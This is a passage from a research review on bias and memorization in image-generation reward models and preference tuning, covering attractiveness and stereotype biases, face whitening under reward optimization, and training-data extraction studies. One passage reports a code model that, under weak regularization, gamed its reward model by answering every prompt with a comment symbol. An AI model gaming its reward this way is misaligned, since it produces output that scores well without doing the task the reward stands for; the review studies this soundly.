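The preference data probably introduced the pattern, because models built on CLIP show it and CLIP itself does not. The LAION predictor is a weaker control. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that predicts human aesthetic preferences, so it also reflects human taste.

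More detailed captions weakened the correlation for most of the preference models and eliminated it for ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's annotation process explains the difference. Its instructions put the least weight on personal taste, and annotators described and scored each image before ranking it, which may have slowed them down. In the study of 47 raters, slower raters also showed less attractiveness bias, though the trend was not statistically significant.

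The editing model may have changed more than attractiveness, for instance by producing cleaner images when it made a face prettier. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with human labels of attractiveness at 0.35 in two separate collections. This correlation is weaker than the one for edited faces, but editing artifacts can't explain it.

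One pair of images shows how strong the bias can be. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, produced an "attractive" face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, a much stronger generator from 2026, produced an "unattractive" version of the same face with no obvious flaws. PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward all scored the older generator's image higher.

Nobody seems to have run the same test with fame in place of attractiveness, and such a test would need to control for color and composition. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 tends to favor bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colors, while PickScore tends to favor the opposite. Mario wears bright red and blue, so HPSv2 might score him above a plumber in gray overalls because of his colors rather than his fame. If PickScore also scored Mario higher, color would be a less likely explanation.

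To guard against this kind of bias, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images they used to train their reward model on Arena votes, so that it would rely less on these features. The model learned from votes cast up to June 2026. The audits in this section tested only older, public reward models, so their results may not apply to it.

### A preference the raters did not supply

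Before it is trained on raters' votes, a reward model has usually learned from a huge collection of captioned images which pictures tend to go with which words. These associations are the model's prior, as distinct from the preferences it learns from raters, and they can survive training on votes.

The clearest evidence of such a prior comes from ProtoBias, a benchmark by Roy and colleagues. Each test has two images and a prompt with a general word, such as "animal" in "An animal stands near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background." One image satisfies the whole prompt but shows an unusual animal, such as a cockroach. The other shows a typical animal, such as a cat, but gets one detail wrong, such as the branch. A good evaluator should score the cockroach image higher. The benchmark has 45,400 pairs covering animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means matching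 a social stereotype.

The correct and incorrect images scored almost the same on two automatic measures of visual quality. Six annotators judged 900 of the pairs. The table shows how often the majority of annotators, and each model, preferred the correct image in those pairs.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
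| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

A judge that couldn't count branches and had no preference for typical images would be right about half the time. ImageReward is close to that level, so its errors may come more from missing details than from a preference for typical images. PickScore and HPSv2 do much worse than chance, choosing the typical but wrong image in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs, which suggests that they favor something about that image.

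CLIPScore, which is CLIP's measure of how well an image matches a text, fails at least as badly on animals and people. It wasn't trained on preference votes, so votes can't be the source of its errors. Since PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, they may have inherited the same weakness. The benchmark doesn't prove that they did, because CLIPScore used a smaller version of CLIP than the other two. A cleaner test would score the same pairs with PickScore and with the exact CLIP model it was built from.

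Roy and colleagues told the annotators to judge only how well each image matched the prompt, and not to favor one for being common, realistic, pretty or typical. The high human scores therefore show that people can ignore typicality when told to, but not what they would choose if asked to click on the image they liked. Many would presumably prefer a cat to a cockroach, regardless of which image matched the prompt better. The people whose votes were used to train PickScore were free to choose the image they liked, so its preference for typical images could come partly from its raters after all.

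ProtoBias also differs from the plumber case in two ways. Its typical image always contains an error, whereas Mario and an original plumber can both satisfy the prompt. This difference should favor Mario, since a model that scores a typical image higher despite an error should be even more likely to do so when there is no error. But the benchmark tests typical members of a category, and Mario is a particular character. A reward model might treat him as the typical video-game plumber, or it might treat a man in overalls holding a wrench as the typical plumber and give Mario no advantage.

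### Scores that follow what is common in the world

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that what a reward model treats as typical depends on what is common. The researchers scored sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They paired the images with prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" and compared the gender gap in scores with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the share of women in each occupation.

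Reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that men mostly do and women higher for jobs that women mostly do. But they also scored men higher for many occupations with a female majority, and the reverse did not happen, so real employment can't be the whole explanation. Stereotypes in the training images or in the raters' choices could produce the same pattern.

On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The gaps were largest for plain portraits and smaller for images with more context, such as a uniform or a workplace, apparently because those details also affected the models' scores. Similarly, an original plumber character might score closer to Mario when shown with a pipe wrench in a flooded kitchen than when just standing there, though nobody has tested this.

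The models in this comparison included CLIP and VQAScore, neither of which learned from preference votes. VQAScore asks a question-answering model whether an image shows what the text describes. So, as with ProtoBias, some of the tendency to favor expected content may have existed before any voting. Abdel Magid and colleagues call the pattern a real-world frequency prior. If it extends to characters, a reward model would favor Mario because he often appears with words like "video-game plumber," even if every rater had been indifferent to him.

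The right fix depends on whether the problem comes from taste or a prior. New instructions or different raters could change the taste in the votes, but they would not necessarily remove a prior that already existed. Training on pairs designed to expose the prior might work better. Roy and colleagues trained their own evaluator on 12,000 ProtoBias pairs, and it chose the correct image in 91% to 98% of new pairs. This success is limited because the new pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, and the evaluator's choices agreed only modestly with those of the human annotators.

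The tuning method also affects whether a generator learns from a reward model's prior. Direct preference optimization on human votes avoids this, but developers often replace the human votes with automatic ones. Shen and colleagues generated 16 candidate images for each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs. A generator trained this way learns from both the reward model's prior and the raters' taste.

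### What happens when a generator follows these scores

Mannering and colleagues tested whether the preference for attractive faces carries over from reward models to the image generators tuned against them. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 against HPSv2.1, and a smaller generator of celebrity-style portraits against PickScore, using methods that pass the reward model's gradient directly into the generator's weights. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and estimated the attractiveness of the faces with a separate model, which agreed with human labels 81% of the time.

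Average attractiveness trended upward in both runs. The faces also became younger and more female, and in the portrait generator, tuning often turned non-white faces white. Tuning also removed visual defects, which probably made faces look more attractive, so a preference for attractive people may not explain the whole rise. A comparison run with a reward that measured only image defects would have helped separate the two effects.

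The researchers also tried ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise from which it makes an image to raise the reward. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face," the generator PixArt-α at first followed the prompt, and its faces averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimizing for HPSv2.1, they averaged 0.87. SDXL-Turbo's average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Optimizing for the reward had overridden an explicit request, which is harder than filling in a detail that the prompt leaves open.

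Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same method to test prompts that don't specify race or gender. For a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, for example, they searched for starting noise that would yield a Black woman, and then optimized the reward for that prompt. With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the faces that had started as non-White ended up classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

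When the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White faces generally stayed non-White. The direction of the reward therefore seems to matter, which makes it less likely that the artificially chosen noise was simply unstable and that any adjustment would return the image to the generator's default. The difference between HPS and CLIP does not necessarily show that votes made the bias worse, because the researchers gave HPS a weight of 5 and CLIP a weight of 0.01, on scores with different scales, so the two rewards might not have applied equal pressure.

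The same method also added content that the prompts did not mention. In a test with full-body images of people, optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Many prompts described ordinary activities, such as eating a pizza or holding a book.

These experiments show that a reward model can change who appears in an image when the prompt doesn't specify this, and sometimes when it does. They don't show that the new face belongs to a real person, and neither team reports checking whether optimized faces resembled particular celebrities. The portrait generator would have suited such a check because it was trained only on photographs of celebrities, which are available for comparison. Celebrities tend to be more attractive than average, so a reward for attractiveness might move faces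 closer to theirs even without any preference for fame.

### Taking a bias out of the score

If a developer can measure an unwanted trait, the simplest remedy is to subtract its effect from the reward. Mannering and colleagues did this for attractiveness. Their corrected score is

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are two numbers to fit. The fitting procedure keeps $\hat S$ close to $S$ while reducing the mutual information between $\hat S$ and $A$, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If attractive faces score too high, $\beta_0$ comes out negative and the correction takes the excess away.

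They fitted the two numbers on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested the correction on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the combinations they tried, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to between −0.01 and 0.11. They did not tune a generator with the corrected scores, so whether its faces would change less is unknown.

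Some developers would not want this correction. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate reward model for portraits, on the grounds that facial attractiveness and correct anatomy are critical in images of people. More attractive faces would be a sign that this system's tuning had worked.

Mannering and colleagues aim for a score that depends on the trait only when the prompt asks for it. The same rule would suit known characters. If a prompt asked for a plumber, for example, an image would not score higher for showing Mario. In the formula, $A$ would become the output of a detector for known characters. Unlike an attractiveness predictor, which can rate any face, this detector would recognize only the characters it had learned, and any character it missed would keep whatever advantage the reward model gives it.

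## Experiments that measure copying before and after preference tuning

Researchers could test whether preference tuning makes an image generator draw known characters more often. They would give the same generic prompts to a base model and its tuned version, then count how often each draws a character such as Mario. No published study appears to have done this for characters or celebrities. The closest experiments measure copied text and code in language models, or the variety of an image generator's pictures. Several found less copying after tuning.

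### New memorization and old

Preference tuning could increase copying in two ways. A model could memorize the preference data and later reproduce it, or it could become more likely to output what it memorized in earlier training. If a model produced more images of Mario after tuning, it would probably have memorized him in earlier training.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied both possibilities in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using a small language model that completes code. They fine-tuned the model on code, trained a reward model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Another model, Gemini Ultra, wrote 6,554 Python examples for the study, which the researchers could include in one stage and leave out of the others.

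The memorization test gave the model the beginning of an example and compared its continuation with the original. The example counted as memorized if the two differed by edits amounting to no more than 10% of their length, and if a control model that had never seen the examples did worse. The control rules out continuations that are easy to guess, such as a closing parenthesis.

In 1,489 of the examples, the researchers inserted one of 100 invented file paths that looked like private data, such as "/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX". As with Mario's red cap, the prompt doesn't supply these paths, so a model that produces one must have learned it in training.

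In the first experiment, the code model had memorized fine-tuning examples that the reward model had never seen. Before reinforcement learning, the code model produced the private-looking paths 54.8% of the time. Afterward, the rate was still 54.8% with a KL penalty weight of 0.5, but it fell to 46.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 12.6% with 0.005. Among the examples without such paths, 319 had been memorized, and 43% to 47% of those were still memorized after reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract says that most memorized examples remain memorized, which slightly overstates the result for this group.

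A weak penalty therefore reduced copying here but made Mario more common in the earlier calculations, because the rewards differed. This reward model scored private-looking and ordinary paths about equally, so it did not favor what the code model had memorized, and a weaker penalty let the code model move away from that material. If raters liked Mario, the reward would favor outputs that included him.

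The second experiment reversed the setup, so the reward model had learned to give the private-looking paths high scores but the code model had never seen them. After reinforcement learning, the code model produced them 0% of the time, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned directly on the same examples. For the other examples, the rates were 0.9% and 17.6%. As with the Mario images, reinforcement learning can't reward an output that the model never produces.

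Neither experiment combined a model that had memorized the paths with a reward model that favored them, which would be the closest match to the case of Mario. The results suggest that a generator is unlikely to learn an unseen character from a reward model's scores alone.

Optimizing for reward can also produce outputs that aren't copies. In one run with a weak KL penalty, the model ended up answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the examples without private-looking paths, and all of those examples had positive labels, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores.

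### Learning directly from the preferred examples

Pappu and colleagues found much more memorization after identity preference optimization (IPO) than after reinforcement learning. IPO is a relative of DPO that also trains directly on preference pairs. After IPO, two Gemma models had memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary examples, compared with 0.9% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure comes from a different model, Gemini Nano-1, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap. For the private-looking paths, the rates were 0.6% with IPO and 0% with reinforcement learning.

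The difference is still plausible because direct preference methods raise the probability of the winning example itself. An image generator tuned this way could memorize particular pictures from a dataset such as Pick-a-Pic. If a winning picture shows Mario in an unusual pose, the generator might learn that pose as well as become more likely to draw Mario.

A model can also memorize the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues found that the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of its training prompts after 70 passes through the data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported a more concerning result in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, only the opening of its chat format and collected 100,000 outputs. Some outputs reproduced questions from the model's reinforcement learning data word for word.

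Barbero and colleagues also compared how likely the model was to produce each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more likely, and some rose from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Even at that higher probability, a question would rarely appear in ordinary use, so the result is consistent with the low rates in the code study. The rise is surprising because the model was rewarded for its answers, not for reciting questions, and the researchers don't know the mechanism. Since this was mathematics training and not tuning on human votes, the result shows only that reinforcement learning can make training text more likely as a side effect.

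### Text that models copied from pretraining

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared copying before and after tuning more directly in *ParaPO*. They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B and two later versions from the Tulu 3 project, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other also trained with DPO and reinforcement learning.

| Version | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Famous texts on request |
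|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

The web and book columns show how often a model closely reproduced the rest of a passage after reading its opening. For creative writing, the researchers asked for stories, poems and speeches and measured the share of 11-word sequences that also appear in the Pile, a large collection of training text. The last column shows how often a model recited a public-domain book's opening or a poem when asked for it by title.

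The last round of tuning cut unrequested copying in creative writing by more than 40%, while recitation on request fell only slightly. The typicality account would suggest that copying should increase, since memorized passages are very probable under the base model and a reward for typical text should make them more so.

This doesn't prove that human preferences caused the drop. The last round combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and their effects can't be separated in the table. Tuned models also tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it, which could lower the web and book scores, though it explains less of the change in creative writing. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have used fine-tuning to extract memorized pretraining data, so the models may still have the text memorized.

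The larger limitation for characters is that the tests count only matching words. A new story about Harry Potter could be full of J. K. Rowling's characters without copying a single sentence. Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target this kind of copying, the kind that matters most for Mario.

### Preference pairs that discourage copying

The same team also built preference data to reduce copying. They found 16,000 passages that a model could continue almost word for word, and had another language model paraphrase them. They then used DPO to train the first model to prefer each paraphrase to the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying from books fell from about 16% to 1.6%, and copying in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. But the model's success rate at reciting famous texts on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%.

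To preserve wanted quotations, the researchers added an instruction to each training pair that either allowed or forbade copying. When it allowed copying, they swapped the labels so that the original passage was preferred. They trained the fully tuned Tulu model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data. The resulting model copied 7.6% of web passages when the instruction forbade copying and 16.1% when it allowed it. Allowing copying also raised its success at reciting famous texts from 10.5% to 27.5%.

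Those figures are good evidence that DPO has no built-in tendency toward or away from copying. With the same passages and the same loss function, the effect depended on which text the researchers marked as the winner. An image version of the experiment could pair Mario with an original plumber, marking Mario as the winner when the prompt names him and the original plumber when it doesn't.

In August 2026, Yang, Liu and Li tried a similar approach with private information in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They invented 100 identifiers and wrote pairs of responses in which the winning response withheld an identifier and the losing response revealed it. They mixed 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs into 1,000 ordinary preference pairs and ran 100 steps of DPO. Their main measure was the average log-probability per token of an identifier's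 hidden part, where a lower value means the model is less likely to reveal it.

With the most privacy data, this value fell from −7.95 to −10.64 in a 270-million-parameter model and from −7.35 to −31.91 in a 2-billion-parameter one. It also became harder to guess from the larger model's probabilities which preference pairs it had trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the guesses scored 0.80 without privacy pairs and between 0.60 and 0.63 with them, although the improvement wasn't consistent across types of data.

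The comparison provides little evidence about whether training can suppress what a model has already memorized, because the version without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers. Yang and colleagues also tested the same 100 identifiers they had used to build the training pairs. Without a separate test set, they could not check whether the model had learned to protect private information in general. Similarly, an image generator might learn to avoid the characters in its training pairs but continue to draw all the others.

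### When image generators lose variety

Researchers have compared the variety of images that models produce before and after tuning, but not the models' reproduction of known characters. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev to score higher on HPSv2.1. Such tuning can lead to what they call "preference mode collapse", in which the generator earns high scores with a narrow range of pictures.

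Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among people's identity, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. Each prompt specifies a feature, such as a particular style, so a generator that doesn't follow these instructions will produce less variety. The table compares the base model with three existing tuning methods and with D²-Align, the researchers' own method.

| Version | HPSv2.1 score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Range of styles | Spread of layouts | Variety of tone |
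|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO achieved the highest rewards but lost variety on all four measures, and Flow-GRPO's range of styles fell by three-quarters. D²-Align raised the reward and improved variety on all four, so tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. Adding CLIP's text-matching score to the reward restored some of DanceGRPO's and Flow-GRPO's lost variety, and both then produced slightly more varied faces than the base model. SRPO, however, became less varied on three of the four measures.

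These results don't show that tuning increases copying, because a generator can become repetitive without copying anyone. DivGenBench compares generated faces with one another and doesn't check them against photographs of celebrities. If a generator gives every portrait the same smooth, symmetrical face, the benchmark will record a collapse even if the face belongs to no real person. The earlier finding that tuning made faces more attractive also lacks a comparison with photographs of celebrities.

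Copying can also increase without any loss of variety. Suppose a generator invented a different animal each time it was asked for a cartoon animal, but after tuning it draws Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny, Pikachu and twenty other famous characters in turn. Its pictures would still look very different from one another, so a diversity score could stay the same while the share of known characters rose from zero to 100%.

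The few character examples in the study point toward less copying. Chen, Hu and colleagues show images from all three existing methods that fail to depict Iron Man and "Big Chungus", an internet meme of an overweight Bugs Bunny, when prompted to. They call this "concept forgetting". The images are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The prompts also asked for these characters, so the images offer little evidence of whether Iron Man would appear in response to a prompt for "a superhero".

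Other results make the forgetting believable. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, it followed prompts less faithfully than its base model, and the problem grew with more training. Such a model will presumably also fail to produce some of the famous characters that prompts request.

### How D²-Align changes the reward

Chen, Hu and colleagues observed that the reward model HPSv2.1 gives high scores to overly smooth, glossy images. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of one such image, bringing it closer to human judgment. Their method, D²-Align, replaces the added word with a learned adjustment to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers the reward model uses to represent the text.

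If $e$ is the prompt's embedding and $b$ is the learned direction, the method first computes two shifted versions, each rescaled to length 1:

$$e_+ = \text{normalize}(e+b), \qquad e_- = \text{normalize}(e-b)$$

It then moves from the second toward the first and slightly beyond it:

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega(e_+ - e_-)$$

The researchers set ω to 1.5 and compute the reward as the similarity between the image's embedding and $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. They first freeze the generator and learn $b$ by searching for the direction that gives the generator's images the highest adjusted reward. Then they freeze $b$ and tune the generator.

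D²-Align's correction doesn't require anyone to name the bias in advance, which is convenient but makes it hard to target a particular bias. The learned direction might reduce a preference for glossy skin without changing a preference for famous characters. In the sample images, D²-Align could still draw Iron Man after the other methods had lost that ability, so reducing mode collapse can increase the reproduction of characters that users request.

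### What a current training recipe rewards

The recipe that Ban and colleagues published in October 2026 gives a good picture of what developers now try to control. Besides the preference score from about 5 million Arena votes, it rewards faithfulness to the prompt and penalizes unwanted additions. The researchers put all three on a common scale and add them with equal weight:

$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

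Each $z$ is a reward after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. Before the addition, detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism can cancel a positive preference score.

None of these components tests for known characters or real people's faces. The closest is a check, applied to every strict prompt, that the image is free of "prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that the prompt did not request. Many prompts don't get this check. The researchers classed "cat in red moccasins" as open, for example, so the penalty for additions wouldn't apply if the generator drew Garfield in red moccasins.

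A detector for unrequested characters could be added to the same system. Ban and colleagues found that their detectors worked better when they could only cancel a reward. The tuned generator then beat its base model in 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when it earned extra reward for passing the detectors' checks. A character detector built this way would cancel the reward for drawing Mario when the prompt asks for a generic plumber, without rewarding the generator for avoiding anything that resembles him.

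The photorealism detector is also close to the missing before-and-after test. When a prompt calls for a non-photographic style, it compares the tuned generator's image with one from the frozen base model to determine which looks more like a photograph. Developers could track tuning's effect on copying throughout training by running a similar detector on generic prompts to determine which image shows a recognizable character.

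### Rewards that penalize copied images

Reinforcement learning can reduce copying in images when copying lowers the reward. In *RLCP*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024) tuned the generator SDXL with a reward that increases as its output becomes less similar to a protected original. The reward is the sum of two distances, one for what the images depict, measured with CLIP, and one for how they look. The training also uses a KL penalty.

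The tests used about 1,000 paintings by Vincent van Gogh, about 1,000 cartoon characters and more than 500 portraits. The table gives a similarity score, where lower means less copying, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality where lower is better.

| Images | Similarity before | Similarity after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 55.2% | 28.5% | 13.4 | 18.1 |
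| Cartoon characters | 70.2% | 20.8% | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Portraits | 52.9% | 25.7% | 12.7 | 17.5 |

Similarity to the cartoon characters fell by about 70%, but quality also fell noticeably. The 70% figure calls for some caution because the similarity score uses the same two distances as the reward. A generator can learn to improve its score without making its characters much harder for people to recognize, and Shi and colleagues report no test with human viewers. One of their other checks is hard to interpret because they describe it as a distance from the training images but count a lower value as less copying.

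The experiment also uses prompts paired with the protected images, so it mostly measures requested reproduction. It doesn't show how often SDXL drew known characters for generic prompts, before or after tuning. Because the reward contains no human votes, the experiment can't show what preference tuning does by default. It does show that the same kind of training can make a generator copy known characters less, so any tendency to copy more must come from what developers reward.

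Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Away from Memorization*, reduced copying without changing the generator's weights. They used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that adjusts the caption's embedding during image generation. Training rewards the controller when the image matches the prompt and constrains it to avoid states likely to end in a near-copy. They used an unusually strong influence of the caption on the image as the warning sign for these states.

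Timing matters for this method. In one example, the generator reproduced a memorized training image even when the caption guided only the first two steps. Across several generators, the controller balanced low copying, image quality and prompt matching better than earlier methods that act during generation. The memorized images presumably remain in the generators' weights.

### Why existing image comparisons can't fill the gap

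Some studies compare copying across released image generators, but the generators differ in much more than preference tuning. *MMDT* (2025) found the most memorization in Stable Diffusion v2 and noted that OpenAI's DALL-E models sometimes refused prompts with celebrities' names. Six open generators also reproduced Getty Images watermarks, while the DALL-E models and Kandinsky 3 did not. Different training data, filters or tuning could explain any of these results.

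Researchers already have most of the tools for a cleaner comparison. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce near-copies of training images. The study generates ten images per prompt, measures their similarity to training images, and, in its controlled experiments, scores them with ImageReward. Running the same prompts through that model before and after preference tuning would show whether higher preference scores come with more near-copies. Testing whether the model reproduces a character such as Mario would require generic prompts and a way to recognize characters in new images.

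## Extraction studies and tests of how often generators produce known characters and faces

Without a test that compares generators before and after preference tuning, the next best evidence is how often released generators reproduce what they learned in training. Extraction studies count near-copies of training images, and recognition tests count outputs that show a known character, face or logo. Both can show that a generator already reproduces material that tuning could make more common in its outputs.

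### Near-copies of training images

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set the pattern for later work. They counted a training image as extracted if the generator produced a picture within a distance of 0.15 of it. For two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixel values each, the distance is

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

It runs from 0 for identical images to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale.

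The researchers mainly targeted Stable Diffusion v1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. Comparison with the training data confirmed 94 near-copies, and a check by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the captions tried, all chosen because duplication makes memorization more likely.

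Most of the extracted images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, partly because of where the researchers looked. But a separate experiment also suggests that duplication increases copying. They trained a small generator on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, then removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained it again. The number of extracted images fell from 1,280 to 986, so duplicates explain some of the copying but far from all of it.

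Google's generator Imagen copied training images more often than Stable Diffusion did. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images the researchers tried, and 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such unusual images. Nasr and colleagues suspect that Imagen memorized more because it was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

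A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion. But an image counted as extracted only if it closely matched a training image, which excludes most of the pictures that would worry a celebrity. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an obvious likeness that didn't count because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image.

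### What newer generators reproduce

Removing duplicates from training data doesn't catch every repeated picture. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4. He found that "template" copies, which reproduce most of a training image but change one region, persist even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

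Online shops are a likely source of memorized images because they can put thousands of designs on the same photograph of a T-shirt or rug, and software that searches for duplicates may treat each result as a new image. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tested 108 ordinary product phrases on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They found 67 memorized templates, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face.

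That T-shirt prompt produced one of the clearest documented cases of an unrequested likeness. The person seems to have been a model in a shop's product photographs, which appeared many times in the training data, so fame probably wasn't the cause. Newer models may reproduce such images less, since Yarkoni and colleagues found only distorted traces of the templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Other evidence on newer generators is patchy. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses a test set of ten images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorized, many of them showing recognizable celebrities. Ten examples show that copying happens, but not how often. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting up to 698 training images in 5,000 attempts from generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The researchers gave the model part of each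 training image to complete. Someone who types a prompt doesn't supply that, so the figure isn't comparable with the 94 from Stable Diffusion.

Researchers still use Stable Diffusion v1.4, partly because they can check its output against public training data. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) added noise to an image and had the model remove it without a prompt, repeating this for thousands of cycles. The image often settled into a memorized one, such as a stock photograph, a watermark or a furnished room from an online shop. One run stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles.

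Many of these pictures rarely appear in the model's normal output, so counting copies there underestimates what it has stored. If a before-and-after test found that tuning made copies rarer, the same procedure could show whether the memorized images were still in the weights.

### How many images it takes to learn a face

A generator can learn what a person looks like without memorizing any single photograph. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training images of a person or art style a generator needs before it can produce a recognizable face or style when a prompt names it. Their estimates for four generators ranged from roughly 200 to 700 images.

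Verma and colleagues compared people who appear in the training data different numbers of times, because the ideal experiment, retraining the same generator with more images of one person each time, would cost millions of dollars. An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), used 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles. The researchers generated 1,000 images for each name and measured their similarity to the training images. They searched for the number of training images at which similarity jumped.

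| Generator | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Three of the thresholds for art styles are below 200, so the lower end of the published range is only approximate. Even the celebrity threshold of 364 images is only about one in six million of the 2.3 billion images in the data.

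Two checks support the estimates. In the earlier version, 15 people rated generated celebrity faces, and their judgments agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. For the later version, the researchers trained models on varying numbers of images of new subjects and found thresholds within about 10% of their estimates.

The exceptions show that a simple image count can miss alternate spellings of a name and whether the person appears alone. The actress Thandiwe Newton appeared in only 172 images under that name, yet Stable Diffusion drew her well. Another 12,177 images had captions with an older spelling, Thandie. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images, but only six showed her alone, and the generator drew her poorly. Characters often appear alone in promotional art, which might make them easier to learn, but Verma and colleagues tested only faces and styles.

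Mario and other very famous characters are probably far above any such threshold. But the thresholds don't measure how often they would appear without being requested, because every prompt in the study named its subject.

### When the prompt names the character

The 50-character study in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (CopyCat) used two measures. The first is the number of characters that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images, detects when the generator makes one image for each character. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human annotators on 82.5% of 200 test images.

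The second measure is whether the image still shows what the user broadly wanted, such as a cartoon mouse in the case of Mickey Mouse. It is needed because a generator could get a perfect score on the first measure by drawing random pictures. Another model estimates the probability that the image fits the general description. An average of about 0.75 indicates a good match and 0.33 a poor one.

| Generator | Characters detected out of 50 | Match with the general request |
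|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 0.73 |
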